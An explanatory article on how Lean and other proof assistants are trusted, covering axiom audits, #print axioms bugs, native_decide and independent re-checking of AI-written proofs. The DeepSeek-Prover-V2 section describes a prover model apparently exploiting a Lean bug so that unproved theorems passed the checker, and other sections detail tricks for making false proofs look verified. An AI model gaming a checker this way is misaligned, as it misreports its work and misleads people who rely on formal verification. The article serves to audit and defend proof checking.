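# Axiom audits and independent re-checking of machine-generated proofs

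## What a proof checker trusts

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical proofs in a formal language and checking every step. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are among the best known. Mathematicians use them for arguments too long or delicate to referee by hand, and engineers use them to prove that software meets its specification. AI systems now write many of these proofs, some far longer than anyone is likely to read. In their MIT lecture notes, *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) mention an AI-generated contribution of over 50,000 lines to a formal proof about sphere packing.

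A formal proof is attractive because readers don't have to trust its author, but they do have to trust the system that checked it. A theorem that a proof assistant accepts may depend on an unproved assumption or on a step that skipped the check, and the checker itself may have a bug. One of the two main defences is an axiom audit, which lists the unproved assumptions behind a theorem. The other is an independent re-check, which runs the finished proof through a checker again, either the same one in a clean process or one that other people wrote.

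### One theorem, from text to kernel

The following Lean theorem is, apart from its letters, an example in Lean's *Tactics*, a tutorial chapter.

```
theorem tiny (A B : Prop) (a : A) (b : B) : A ∧ B ∧ A := by
  apply And.intro a
  exact And.intro b a
```

The first line states that for any propositions A and B, given a proof a of A and a proof b of B, the proposition "A and B and A" holds. The lines after `by` are tactics, commands that tell Lean how to build the proof. The rule `And.intro` combines proofs of two propositions into a proof of both.

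Lean parses this text and passes it to the elaborator, the part of Lean that translates what users write into a much simpler core language. The elaborator expands notation, fills in what the user left out and runs the tactics. For the proof, it produces a proof term, the complete formal proof object:

```
fun A B a b => ⟨a, b, a⟩
```

This term is a function that takes the two propositions and their proofs and returns the proofs combined in the right order. A longer, five-line tactic script produces exactly the same term, so the term doesn't reflect the script's style.

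In Lean, a proposition is a type and its proofs are the members of that type. A small program called the kernel therefore decides whether a finished proof is valid by checking that a term has the right type. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing proof checkers, describes the steps. The kernel confirms that the theorem's name is new and its statement is well formed, then works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the statement. For example, if a theorem states A ∧ B ∧ A, and a and b are proofs of A and B, then b and a together prove B ∧ A, and putting a in front gives a proof of A ∧ B ∧ A. The types match, so Lean adds the theorem to its environment, the table of everything declared so far.

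Suppose a tactic has a bug and builds ⟨b, b, a⟩. That term proves B ∧ B ∧ A, which doesn't match the stated theorem, so the kernel rejects it. A bug in a tactic can waste the user's time but cannot by itself make a false theorem pass, and the same is true of the elaborator when it is building proofs. Freer and Subramanian compare this to cryptography, where a small verifier checks a certificate regardless of how the prover found it. They put Lean's kernel at about 8,000 lines of C++. Mathlib, the community's mathematical library, held 266,437 theorems when they wrote.

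The elaborator also translates the theorem's statement. If it turned A ∧ B ∧ A into A ∧ A ∧ A, the kernel would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Nowak (2025) raised this concern with Lean's developers and users on their chat server, in *Is elaboration part of trusted code?*. Henrik Böving replied that such a bug is very unlikely, because the wrong statement would still have to type-check and be provable in the way the user expects. Nowak gave the example of an elaborator that turns every term into the constant True, with which nearly all of Mathlib would still compile. Kenny Lau answered that 0 = 1 would then compile too, and that people writing Mathlib would notice because they run into false statements all the time.

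The developers' argument is persuasive for accidental errors, but it assumes that whoever states the theorem and whoever proves it want the same thing. Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation* explains that any command in a file may define new syntax, which is available from the next command on. An author could therefore use new syntax to make a statement look stronger than it is, without relying on a bug.

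### Axioms, sorry and a proof of False

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses three standard ones, and a user can declare more in one line. The only requirement is that the statement be well formed. It need not be true:

```
axiom oops : False
theorem two_is_five : 2 = 5 := oops.elim
```

False is the proposition with no proofs. To use a proof of a proposition, one shows that the conclusion follows in every case in which the proof could have arisen. For False there are no cases to check, so any conclusion follows. `elim` applies this reasoning in the second line, which would still work if 2 = 5 were replaced with any other statement, including its negation.

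Lean cannot check that a new axiom is consistent with the rest, and an inconsistent one can look harmless. Lean's *Axioms* gives the example of a principle that holds in some programming languages. It concerns a function f that works on lists of any type and a function g on single elements. The principle is that applying g to every element and then applying f gives the same result as applying f first and then g. Lean's logic permits an f that empties lists of natural numbers and leaves all other lists unchanged. Take a one-element list of some other type and a g that sends every element to 42. Applying g first gives [42], which f then empties. Applying f first leaves the list unchanged, and g then turns it into [42]. The principle therefore makes the empty list equal to [42], and a short proof of False follows.

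The most common unproved assumption is `sorry`, a placeholder that authors write where a proof is still missing. Lean fills the gap with an axiom called sorryAx, which can prove any statement. This is useful during drafting, but a `sorry` can sit several files away from the theorem that depends on it. Lean's editor marks a theorem as proved with blue double check marks even when one of the results it uses contains a `sorry`.

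A soundness bug is an error that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. It has the same effect as a false axiom, but it would not appear in a list of axioms because it is never declared. Once the checker accepts a single proof of False, every other statement can be proved from it in one line.

### Two ways to keep the checker small

A proof checker is itself software, so it also needs a reason to be trusted. Barendregt (2007), in *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry*, answered that the chain of tools checking tools has to end with one simple enough to trust. The older approach to this is named after N. G. de Bruijn, who built the early proof checker Automath. A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if it allows, in the wording of Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk, "independent checking by a small program". The assistant stores the low-level proof in full, and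 anyone can write a separate program to check it. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, says the main selling point is that the person who writes that program can distrust the supplied proof absolutely. Lean and Rocq belong to this tradition. Lean can export its declarations and proof terms to a plain data file that a checker containing no Lean code can read.

Storing whole proofs takes memory, which led to the other design. In 1972 Robin Milner built a proof checker at Stanford called LCF, short for Logic for Computable Functions. It ran on a machine that could address little more than 1 MB, and proofs filled that memory. Gordon recounts in *From LCF to HOL* that Milner decided the successor system at Edinburgh would keep only the theorems and discard the steps.

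To stop users from writing down a theorem without proving it, Milner designed a programming language, ML, in which "theorem" is a protected type of data. Users can obtain a value of that type only by starting from an axiom or calling a function that carries out a rule of inference. One such function might take the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and return "B". Users can write programs of any complexity on top of these functions, and ML's type checker prevents them from forging a theorem. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019) describes Isabelle's kernel as based on this design.

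In an LCF system, only the kernel can create theorems, but by default it doesn't record proofs for another program to check. Rerunning a proof uses the same kernel again. Paulson, who helped build such systems and prefers them, grants that a sceptic has to trust the kernel.

A small checker does not guarantee soundness either. HOL, a descendant of LCF, at first let users define a constant c by any equation c = t. Gordon recalls that the rule looked obviously correct until Mark Saaltink and Roger Jones independently noticed that it was unsound, because t could mention a type that c did not. For example, let t be the claim that any two elements of the type α are equal. This is true if α has one element and false if α has two, and since c does not mention α, the definition makes c equal to both true and false. Adding side conditions fixed the rule, and Andrew Pitts was later commissioned to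 validate the rules, which he did with informal proofs.

Some verification tools have no such kernel. Dafny is a programming language with built-in specifications, and Verus does a similar job for Rust programs. The programmer writes down what each function requires and what it must guarantee. The tool translates the code and these specifications into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, an automatic program that decides whether such formulas can be satisfied. The solver searches for a case in which the program violates its specification, and if it reports that none exists, the program counts as verified. Solvers can produce a certificate of their reasoning, but usually they return only the answer. There is then no proof term to send to a second checker, and the user has to trust both the translation and a solver much larger than Lean's kernel. However, the programmer writes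 far less proof by hand. The Lean project set out to combine solver-like automation with a small kernel.

### Honest and malicious proofs

The trusted base of a proof is everything that must work correctly for acceptance to mean that the proof is valid. For a Lean proof exported to an external checker, *Type Checking in Lean 4* lists Lean's logic, the checker, the compiler or interpreter used to build or run it, and the hardware and operating system. For a proof checked only inside Lean, the trusted base also includes the parser, the elaborator and the rest of the Lean system.

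The reason is metaprograms, which are code that runs while Lean is building a proof. Tactics are the familiar kind, and any file can define new ones. Normally, the kernel checks every theorem before it enters Lean's environment. But metaprograms can perform arbitrary actions on the computer, including adding a theorem to the environment that the kernel never checked. Tactics therefore need no trust once a kernel they can't tamper with has checked the result, but the common claim that they never need any is slightly too strong.

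How much this matters depends on who wrote the proof. The Lean reference manual calls a proof attempt honest if it is meant to produce a valid proof. An honest attempt may contain mistakes, including bugs in tactics, but no code whose only evident purpose is to get around the system, such as the option that turns off the kernel check. Malicious code is written to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the machine. The manual classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs as malicious.

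Freer and Subramanian note that a language model may not be trying to fool its user, but will find workarounds that make the code compile, whether or not they are sound. They conclude that the same checks apply. This seems right, because a search that succeeds whenever Lean accepts the file will tend to find whatever Lean accepts, regardless of motive.

The label decides which checks a proof needs. According to the Lean manual, the editor's check marks are enough for everyday honest work. For anything possibly malicious, the manual recommends comparator, a tool that checks a submission against a trusted copy of the statement. An earlier edition already classed AI output as possibly malicious, but its examples of high-risk settings were proof marketplaces and competitions with large rewards. The current edition adds unaligned AI. In 2022, Paulson imagined a contractor who cuts corners on a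 verified operating system and hides it by tampering with how formulas are displayed. He remarked that designing a proof assistant against such threats smacked of paranoia, but the manual now advises guarding against deliberate deception when a proof is AI-written.

Anyone who receives such a proof needs to establish what it assumed, whether a kernel checked it, and whether it proves the intended statement. The last is the hardest to automate. *Type Checking in Lean 4* warns of authors who redefine something deep in the dependencies, where no referee will look, or who use Unicode characters that resemble others. A formal statement can also differ from the intended one without any cheating. For example, Mathlib has a lemma giving the derivative of xᵖ as p·xᵖ⁻¹ for all real x and p. The lemma covers even the square root (p = ½) at 0, where the function has no derivative, because Mathlib defines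 the derivative to be 0 wherever none exists.

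## Lean's list of the axioms behind a theorem

The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, prints a list of all the axioms the theorem depends on, directly or through other results. This list, called an axiom report, reveals `sorry` placeholders that the editor's check marks can miss.

### How Lean finds the axioms

In Lean, a theorem has a name, a type (the statement) and a body (the proof term). The type and body refer to constants, which are the named definitions, theorems and axioms already in the environment. Those constants have types and bodies of their own, so Lean can trace the references back from a theorem until none are left.

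The function that does this is `collectAxioms`. Lean's documentation describes it as collecting all the axioms that a constant uses "transitively", meaning through any number of intermediate results. Another copy of the Lean documentation shows more of the inside: a set of names already visited, an array of the axioms found so far, and a function `collect` that calls itself. In pseudocode, it works like this:

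```
collect(c):
    if c is in visited: stop
    add c to visited
    look up c in the environment; if it is missing: stop
    if c is an axiom: add c to axioms
    for each constant d in the type of c: collect(d)
    if c has a body:
        for each constant d in the body of c: collect(d)
    if c is an inductive type:
        for each constructor k of c: collect(k)
```

The visited set saves a lot of work, because two lemmas often share most of their dependencies. It also prevents endless loops through inductive types, which are defined by listing constructors, the ways of building their members. For example, the natural numbers, Nat in Lean, have two constructors, zero and the successor of a number. Nat leads to the successor constructor, whose type mentions Nat again.

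The following file contains a lemma without a proof, a theorem that uses the lemma, and a second theorem that uses a custom axiom. The comments show Lean's output.

```
theorem le_sq (n : Nat) : n ≤ n * n := by
  sorry

theorem nine_le : 9 ≤ 9 * 9 := le_sq 9

axiom not_seven (n : Nat) : n * n ≠ 7

theorem five_sq : 5 * 5 ≠ 7 := not_seven 5

#print axioms le_sq    -- 'le_sq' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
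#print axioms nine_le  -- 'nine_le' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
#print axioms five_sq  -- 'five_sq' depends on axioms: [not_seven]
```

For `nine_le`, Lean first follows the constants in the statement, which stand for the numbers, multiplication and ≤. None of them leads to an axiom. The proof term contains `le_sq`, so Lean then checks that lemma and finds `sorryAx` in its body. Lean therefore lists `sorryAx` for `nine_le`, although the text of `nine_le` contains no `sorry`.

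The list depends on the proof Lean has, not on whether the theorem is true. Lean could prove that 9 is at most 81 without the lemma, but the report for `nine_le` still contains `sorryAx`. `not_seven` is true, since 7 is not a square, but Lean would list a false axiom in the same way, so someone has to read the names and decide which are acceptable. `collectAxioms` also doesn't check proof terms, so a theorem that a metaprogram added without a kernel check can have a clean list.

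### The three standard axioms

Three names turn up in the reports of most ordinary mathematics. Lean's manual gives their statements, which are, leaving out some technical detail:

```
propext          : (a ↔ b) → a = b
Quot.sound       : r a b → Quot.mk r a = Quot.mk r b
Classical.choice : Nonempty α → α
```

The first, propositional extensionality, makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, so either can replace the other wherever it occurs in a proof.

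Given a relation r on a type, Lean can form a new type, called a quotient, in which related elements count as one. `Quot.mk r a` is the element of the quotient that comes from a. `Quot.sound` is the axiom that `Quot.mk r a` and `Quot.mk r b` are equal whenever r relates a to b. For example, if r relates integers that differ by a multiple of 5, then 2 and 7 give the same element of the quotient.

`Classical.choice` takes a proof that a type has at least one member and returns a member, without specifying which one. Lean's rules alone don't allow this, because the claim that a member exists is a proposition, and a program cannot extract the member from its proof.

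Many users rely on the axiom of choice without intending to. An example in Lean's manual, `nextOdd`, takes a number k and returns k if it is odd and k + 1 otherwise, together with a proof that the result is correct. The report for it lists all three axioms, including choice. According to the manual, this is because the proof splits into two cases with the tactic `by_cases`, which relies on the law of excluded middle, "p or not p", and Lean's library derives that law from choice. The function still runs because the axioms occur only in the proof.

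The derivation, which goes back to Radu Diaconescu, needs all three axioms. For any proposition p, a proposition x has property U if x = True or p holds, and property V if x = False or p holds. True has property U and False has property V, so choice can select a u with property U and a v with property V. Then either p holds, or u = True and v = False, so u and v differ. If p holds, every proposition has both properties, so U and V are equal at every x by propositional extensionality. Functions with equal values are equal, which follows from `Quot.sound`, so U and V are the same property. Choice then selects the same proposition both times, so u = v. This means that if u and v differ, p is false, which gives "p or not p".

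Mathematicians accept these axioms because they already reason this way. There is also good reason to think the axioms are consistent with the rest of Lean. If we read types as sets and propositions as truth values, all three are true because equivalent propositions have the same truth value, related elements belong to the same equivalence class, and choice is the axiom of choice from set theory. A contradiction in Lean's logic would then imply a contradiction in set theory with some very large sets added. This argument does not cover arbitrary axioms that a user declares.

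If the list is empty, Lean prints that the theorem "does not depend on any axioms". In *What does "no axioms" really mean?*, Roberts (2024) asked Lean's users how literally to take this. Floris van Doorn answered that such a theorem depends only on the rules of the type theory. Those rules are also assumptions, but they are the same for every theorem, and Lean never lists them.

### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the theorems that were not there

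In April 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had solved 49 of the 657 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems in Lean. Jiang (2025) started a discussion titled *DeepSeek-Prover V2* on Lean's chat server. The next day Wang Jingting pointed out that both proofs in an appendix to DeepSeek's paper used the tactic `apply?` and did not seem to prove anything.

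`apply?` searches the library for a result that fits the current goal. If nothing finishes the proof, it prints partial suggestions and closes the goal with a `sorry`, so that the user can carry on working. Lean should then warn that the theorem uses `sorry`. In the version DeepSeek used, Lean 4.9.0, it sometimes didn't. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, reduced the problem to a few lines, which Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, shortened further:

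```
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type _
  apply?
```

Lean 4.9.0 accepted this text without an error or a warning because two harmless-looking features of Lean interacted. The underscore in the second line leaves open a type's universe level, its place in Lean's hierarchy of types. Nothing in the statement settles the level, so Lean should report an error. But Lean hides error messages that contain a "synthetic" `sorry`, which it is meant to insert only after reporting an error, because such messages would usually repeat the earlier one. `apply?` inserted a synthetic `sorry` without reporting anything first. Zhu worked out from the source code that the message about the universe level contained that `sorry`, so Lean hid the message. The error still stopped the elaborator before it reached the step that adds the theorem to the environment and gives the warning.

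So the theorem did not exist, and any attempt to use `f` on the next line produced the error "unknown identifier". Morrison therefore classed the failure as a bad user interface bug, not a soundness bug. A full build succeeded, even with the option that turns warnings into failures. lean4checker, which sends finished declarations through the kernel again, also succeeded because there was no theorem `f` to check.

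The axiom report would have caught it, though not in the intended way. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, explains that `#print axioms` would have returned an error that the theorem did not exist, rather than listing sorryAx. A script that only checked that "sorryAx" was absent from the output would have accepted the proof. A sound test checks that Lean printed an axiom report and that every axiom in it is on an approved list.

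DeepSeek apparently did neither. Huajian Xin, who answered questions about the previous version of the prover, said in Jiang's thread that the old version's checker had relied on Lean's warning messages and that the new one should work the same way. As far as anyone could tell, the faulty proofs had little effect on the published scores. DeepSeek had released 439 proofs for miniF2F, a benchmark of school competition problems, and David Xu ran `#print axioms` on all of them. The command reported two as unknown constants. One was the proof with `apply?`, and the other had run out of memory and passed on a larger machine. The faulty proof belonged to the validation set, so it didn't affect the headline score of 217 out of 244 on the test set. The two faulty PutnamBench proofs came from a smaller 7-billion-parameter version of the model. Rute expected the true PutnamBench figure to be close to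 49, but the proofs weren't public at the time. In 2026 *ProofGate*, an audit of published output from AI provers, examined 635 miniF2F proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and another model, Kimina-Prover, and found no `sorry` and no axioms beyond those that record trust in the compiler.

Whether the model "found" the bug depends partly on what "found" means. Zhu first thought it was a coincidence but later retracted that. The 7B model repeatedly used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function from cardinals (the sizes of finite and infinite sets) to natural numbers. The function is irrelevant to these problems, but it creates the kind of open universe level that triggers the bug. DeepSeek's paper had presented this as a skill the model had discovered. Zhu suggested it was closer to "discovering the skill to exploit a bug in the proving environment". Zhu's reading is more convincing, because the training rewarded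 proofs that the checker accepted, and a model that makes enough attempts will come across a combination like this without needing to understand the bug.

### An empty list for a proof of False

While looking into DeepSeek's proofs on a current version of Lean, Zhu found a second fault, in the axiom report itself. Rute at first confused the two faults and suggested that the model had learned to get around `#print axioms`. The model had not learned this. Lean 4.9.0 did not have the second fault, and nobody had evidence that DeepSeek used the command.

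The example in Jiang's thread is again a theorem `f : False`. Its proof is a plain `sorry` and contains a universe level that the statement does not mention. Lean 4.18.0 correctly reported that `f` depended on `sorryAx`, but a release candidate of Lean 4.19.0 reported that it depended on no axioms.

Lean 4.19 checks some declarations in the background while it processes the rest of the file. In this case it reported an error, but it had already entered `f` in the table that users see. The kernel's own table had no `f`. `#print axioms` found the name in the first table, so it gave no error. It then looked for the contents of `f` in the second table, found nothing and stopped without a message, as in the fourth line of the pseudocode above. It therefore returned an empty list for a proof of False, which is about the worst answer it could give. However, the build failed with a visible error,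 and the kernel rejected any theorem that used `f`.

Other tools had the same fault. In Wieser (2025), *Checking axioms with leanchecker*, the developer of SafeVerify, a tool that compares submitted proofs with trusted statements, offered it as a stricter alternative. Zhu replied that SafeVerify called the same code as `#print axioms` and would also return an empty list for the bad example. Tools that share `collectAxioms` therefore don't provide independent checks of a proof's axioms.

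Lean's developers repaired the `apply?` problem in two steps. The first, in Lean 4.13.0, came several months before anyone connected the bug with DeepSeek. It moved the check for universe levels later, so that Lean adds the theorem and gives the warning. Zhu then found a variant that still worked in the current version, using a `partial` definition, which Lean doesn't require to terminate. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.20.0* (2025) records the second repair, which makes `apply?` insert an ordinary `sorry`, which hides no other messages. The same release notes have no entry for the empty axiom list in Lean 4.19.

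The episode also revealed disagreement about what the command is for. Patrick Massot called it a convenience command whose bugs have nothing to do with soundness. Zhu objected that people expect it to be correct, and that announcements of important formal proofs, including AlphaProof's from Google DeepMind, usually cite its output. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) proposed an officially supported tool that would track axioms without relying on `collectAxioms` and whose failures would be treated as seriously as kernel bugs. In the same discussion, Niels Voss noted that a Lean file can change the behaviour of `#print axioms` itself. An auditor who runs the command inside an untrusted file is therefore trusting that the file's author has not done this.

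### Axioms behind axioms and inductive types

A report can also be incomplete because `collectAxioms` doesn't follow every route to an axiom. For example, it used to miss axioms that appeared only in the statements of other axioms. Suppose a file declares a number N by an axiom and then declares a second axiom, that N is prime. A theorem that uses the second axiom depends on both, but the old code listed the second without checking its statement, so it could miss the first. According to Lean's release notes, which describe the fix, the bug could also drop an axiom that marks trust in the compiler from the list for theorems that use native evaluation. The omission could therefore be more serious than in this example.

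Lean issue 15226 concerns axioms that `collectAxioms` misses when a theorem depends on them through an imported inductive type. For example, an inductive type might have a constructor that accepts any number below the same axiom N. Every theorem about this type would depend on N, even if its statement and proof never mention N by name. `collectAxioms` may be able to reach N only by going from the theorem to the type, then to the constructor, and then to the constructor's type. If it misses one of these steps for a type from another file, its list omits N, and an auditor can't tell from the list that anything is missing.

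### Assumptions written as hypotheses

Some assumptions never appear in the list even when the command works perfectly. The theorem `five_sq` above relied on the axiom `not_seven`. The following version takes the same claim as a hypothesis:

```
theorem five_sq' (h : ∀ n : Nat, n * n ≠ 7) : 5 * 5 ≠ 7 := h 5
```

Lean reports that this theorem does not depend on any axioms. Its proof term is a function that takes h and applies it to 5. Inside that function, h is a variable, not a constant, so it has no entry in the environment. `collectAxioms` follows only constants and therefore skips it.

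The answer is correct. `five_sq` claims outright that 5 · 5 ≠ 7, while `five_sq'` claims only that this follows from h. Anyone who wants the conclusion on its own must supply a proof of h, and if that proof uses an axiom, the axiom appears in the report for the new theorem. The danger is that a reader looks at the conclusion and the clean list and overlooks the hypothesis. In an extreme case, a file might contain

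```
theorem flt (h : FermatLastTheorem) : FermatLastTheorem := h
```

where `FermatLastTheorem` is Mathlib's formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. The report for `flt` contains at most the standard axioms. Here the trick is obvious, but an author can also bundle assumptions into a structure, so that the statement shows only the structure's name.

Hypotheses are still often better than axioms. In *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics*, Baek (2026) proved properties of programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain, with AI agents writing the proofs. One of these programs, WETH9, holds about 2.16 million ether. It stores each user's balance in a slot whose address comes from a hash function, Keccak-256, and two users with the same slot would overwrite each other's balances. Baek therefore takes as a hypothesis that the particular keys touched in a given history have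 different slots, which anyone with the history can check by computing the hashes. An axiom that Keccak-256 never gives two inputs the same hash would be more convenient, but it is false because there are many more possible inputs than the 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, and a counting argument would turn it into a proof of False.

This makes the theorem's statement longer. The theorem that a WETH9 holder can withdraw their money has 27 explicit hypotheses and nine conclusions, and its axiom report lists only the three standard axioms. The report is accurate, but the theorem applies to the real contract only if the hypotheses hold for it. One hypothesis describes the contract's initial storage. Baek proved that a freshly deployed copy satisfies it, but had not checked the live contract's storage. Baek also had Lean check counterexamples showing that important hypotheses could not be dropped, and one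 of these counterexamples refuted an assumption in the project's own earlier theorems. An assumption that can never hold makes a theorem useless, and the axiom list does not show this problem.

The list also doesn't reveal misleading definitions. In Rute's example, a file redefines addition on the natural numbers as multiplication and then proves 1 + 0 = 0. The list has no unexpected axioms, because the theorem really states that 1 · 0 = 0, which is true.

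### One theorem, three lists

The axioms Lean lists for a theorem depend on the proof and the version of Lean. *The Footprint Moved*, published in November 2026 on Artificial Wasteland, a website written by instances of an AI model, describes a one-line theorem whose list changed although the file did not. The theorem states that if the test `m % 2 == 0` returns true, then m % 2 = 0. Lean 4.35.0 lists `propext` and `Quot.sound` for it, and Lean 4.36.0 adds `Classical.choice`.

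The difference comes from a step that Lean fills in automatically. In Lean, `==` is a program that returns true or false, while `=` is a proposition. Converting one to the other requires a proof that the program returns the correct answer for natural numbers, and Lean searches its library for that proof. Lean 4.36.0 no longer contains the proof that earlier versions found, so the search finds a more general result, whose proof uses the axiom of choice. When Artificial Wasteland manually raised the priority of a third proof in the library, Lean listed no axioms for the same file. A Lean developer had proposed that priority change for an unrelated reason, to keep the search from growing too large.

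All three lists are equally good for ruling out sorryAx and custom axioms, but the change matters for stronger claims. Most of the site's pages stated that their theorems avoided the axiom of choice, and under Lean 4.36.0 this was no longer true of eight theorems in three files. The site's instructions for reproducing the results did not help much, because only one of the 25 sets specified a Lean version, and running them produced no error even when the forbidden axiom appeared. Adding one declaration at the top of each file fixed the problem by supplying an axiom-free proof for Lean to use.

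Artificial Wasteland also describes a newer command, `lake check`, whose output resembles that of `#print axioms` but isn't limited to the axioms behind one theorem. It re-checks a whole project, then prints every axiom it found in the export, which includes Lean's own basic library. For a project with a single theorem that uses no axioms, it listed all three of Lean's standard axioms.

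## Proofs that rest on compiled computation

An axiom report can list axioms that no person wrote. Lean generates them when a proof uses native evaluation, in which compiled code does a calculation and Lean accepts the result without a kernel check.

### Why the kernel is slow

In 1732 Leonhard Euler found that 641 divides 2³² + 1. The following Lean proof leaves the arithmetic to compiled code:

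```
theorem euler : 641 ∣ 2 ^ 32 + 1 := by native_decide
```

Lean's library has a program that tests divisibility and returns true or false, with a proof that its answers are correct. To prove the theorem, Lean only has to establish that the program returns true for these two numbers. The tactic `decide` has the kernel run the program. `native_decide` compiles the program and runs it, and if the result is true, it adds an axiom, which for this theorem looks roughly like this:

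```
axiom euler._native.native_decide.ax_1_1 :
    decide (641 ∣ 2 ^ 32 + 1) = true
```

The kernel checks the short step from this axiom to the theorem but doesn't repeat the division.

The kernel could easily do this division, but not a search through hundreds of billions of cases. It evaluates a program by rewriting a term step by step, while compiled code runs directly on the processor. In *Trusting native_decide*, Voss (2025) asked how native evaluation could become trustworthy. Mario Carneiro, who works on an alternative Lean checker, replied that the kernel's own algorithm is hardly optimized. The kernel has shortcuts for arithmetic on Lean's natural numbers, but if a user defined the same type under another name, it would treat 1,000 as a chain of a thousand successors. More shortcuts would help, but each adds code that must be trusted, and Carneiro said that the growing list of shortcuts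 had already introduced two soundness bugs.

### One axiom for each computation

Up to Lean 4.28, all native evaluations shared a general axiom, `Lean.ofReduceBool`. Kyle Miller described the procedure in Rothgang's *Linter for native_decide* (2025). The `native_decide` tactic stored the program under a new name and applied the axiom, which made the kernel call the compiled code while checking the proof. The axiom report showed `Lean.ofReduceBool`, and in later versions also `Lean.trustCompiler`, regardless of what the program had calculated.

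Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, argued that an auditor could do little with this entry except confirm that it was absent. The compiled program may not match the definition that the kernel sees, because Lean lets authors substitute other code for a function. Two attributes, `implemented_by` and `extern`, allow this without proof that the two versions agree. A third, `csimp`, requires a proof, but Lean did not track the axioms that the proof used.

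Carneiro gave an example that exploits this. It defines a constant `lie` as false, then adds a temporary `csimp` rule that makes the compiler replace `lie` with true. The rule's "proof" refers to itself. Compiled code now returns true where the kernel computes false, which gives a proof of False. The example then redefines `bv_decide`, a tactic for statements about fixed-width binary numbers, to use this contradiction. When a theorem `foo : False` is proved "by `bv_decide`", the axiom audit lists only `Lean.ofReduceBool`, as it would for a genuine use of the tactic. By then the rule has expired, and printing the definitions reveals nothing unusual.

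*Heads up* (Breitner, 2026) announced the current design in February 2026, and *Lean 4.29.0* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) lists it among that release's highlights. The tactic now runs the program itself and adds a separate axiom for each result. Each axiom's name includes `_native` and the name of the tactic that produced it, and clicking on it in the editor leads to where the tactic was called. Lean 4.35.0 removed the old machinery.

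An auditor can therefore count the native evaluations behind a theorem and read the axiom for each one. In Carneiro's example, the axiom would be that a certain program returns true, and the kernel could quickly show that the program returns false. The kernel can't check a large computation this way, but someone can repeat the calculation with other software. An axiom's name is not enough to identify it as a native evaluation, because a metaprogram can add any axiom under any name.

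The change also helps with re-checking. Lean's manual explains that external checkers could not check the old proofs because they had no access to the compiler. They can now take the native axioms as given and check the rest of the proof, though the compiler is no more reliable than before.

### A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Compiled code can also disagree with a definition by accident. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes one such bug, which the security company found in September 2026 while trying out a new code review method with GPT-5.6. The bug was in `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, Lean's low-level function for extracting part of a string.

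For a one-byte piece starting at an extremely large position, far past the end of the string, this function's definition gives the empty string. The compiled version returned the entire original string. Ordinary evaluation could therefore prove that the piece was empty, while `native_decide` proved that it was the full string. Together, the two proofs make the empty string equal to a non-empty one. From that contradiction, Trail of Bits derived Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and the editor marked it as proved.

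The axiom report for the theorem, `flt`, listed the three standard axioms and `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`. The kernel had correctly accepted a valid argument from a false axiom, so this was not a kernel soundness bug. All stable Lean versions up to 4.33.1 had the fault. Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory-safety problem about three hours after the report, and removed the disagreement between definition and compiled code five days after it.

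The case weakens an argument Henrik Böving had made in Carneiro's thread. He said that `bv_decide` runs only code from Lean's core library, where people can review the substitutions, so a user who trusts the substitutions has only the compiler left to trust. The faulty string function was also part of Lean itself. Trail of Bits did not show that `bv_decide` could prove False, but reviewed core code can evidently contain such errors.

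### 4,381,047 axioms for matrix multiplication

The usual method of multiplying two 3×3 matrices takes 27 multiplications of entries. In 1976 Julian Laderman found a method that takes 23. Like most fast methods, it is bilinear: each product multiplies a linear combination of entries from the first matrix by one from the second, and each entry of the answer is a linear combination of these products. The rank of the problem is the smallest number of products a bilinear method can use. Over the field with two elements, where 1 + 1 = 0, every coefficient is 0 or 1, so a finite but enormous search could settle whether 22 products are enough.

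The lower bound rose quickly in 2026. *A Structural Proof of the Lower Bound 21 for 3x3 Matrix Multiplication* (2026) proved that the multiplication needs at least 21 products, and Rudich and Rousseau (2026), in *Lower Bound of 22 for 3x3 Matrix Multiplication over the Integers*, proved 22. Both Lean proofs rely only on the kernel. Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the million-line proof of 22, but its designers arranged the definitions so that an auditor has to read only about 1,000 lines. Rudich and Rousseau tell auditors to confirm that the axiom report lists only the three standard axioms, and then to replay the build with an independent kernel so that nothing in the unread files can distort the list.

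*The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (Tomar, October 2026) proves that Laderman's method is optimal over F2. The result also covers bilinear methods with integer coefficients, because any such method still works over F2 when its coefficients are reduced modulo 2. Tomar used AI tools to find the proof and write both of its Lean versions.

The argument assumes a method with 22 products and considers the 22 combinations it takes from the first matrix. A search lists, up to symmetry, every set of 22 combinations that satisfies certain necessary conditions, and shows that none can be completed to a working method. The search programs produce certificates, which checkers written in Lean examine. Tomar proved in the kernel that whenever one of these checkers returns true, the claim it checked is true. If a search program makes a mistake or a batch of certificates is missing, a check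 or the final assembly fails, so nobody has to trust the search programs.

Running the checkers took the most computation. In the first version, compiled code did most of this work because it was 100 to 1,000 times faster than the kernel. The computation took about 478,000 vCPU-hours, or 55 years on one virtual processor core. Each of the 4,381,024 batches and 23 further evaluations had its own axiom, so the axiom report lists 4,381,047 native axioms besides the standard three. That is too many to read one by one, but each name identifies a batch, and the kernel checks that the batches together cover the whole search.

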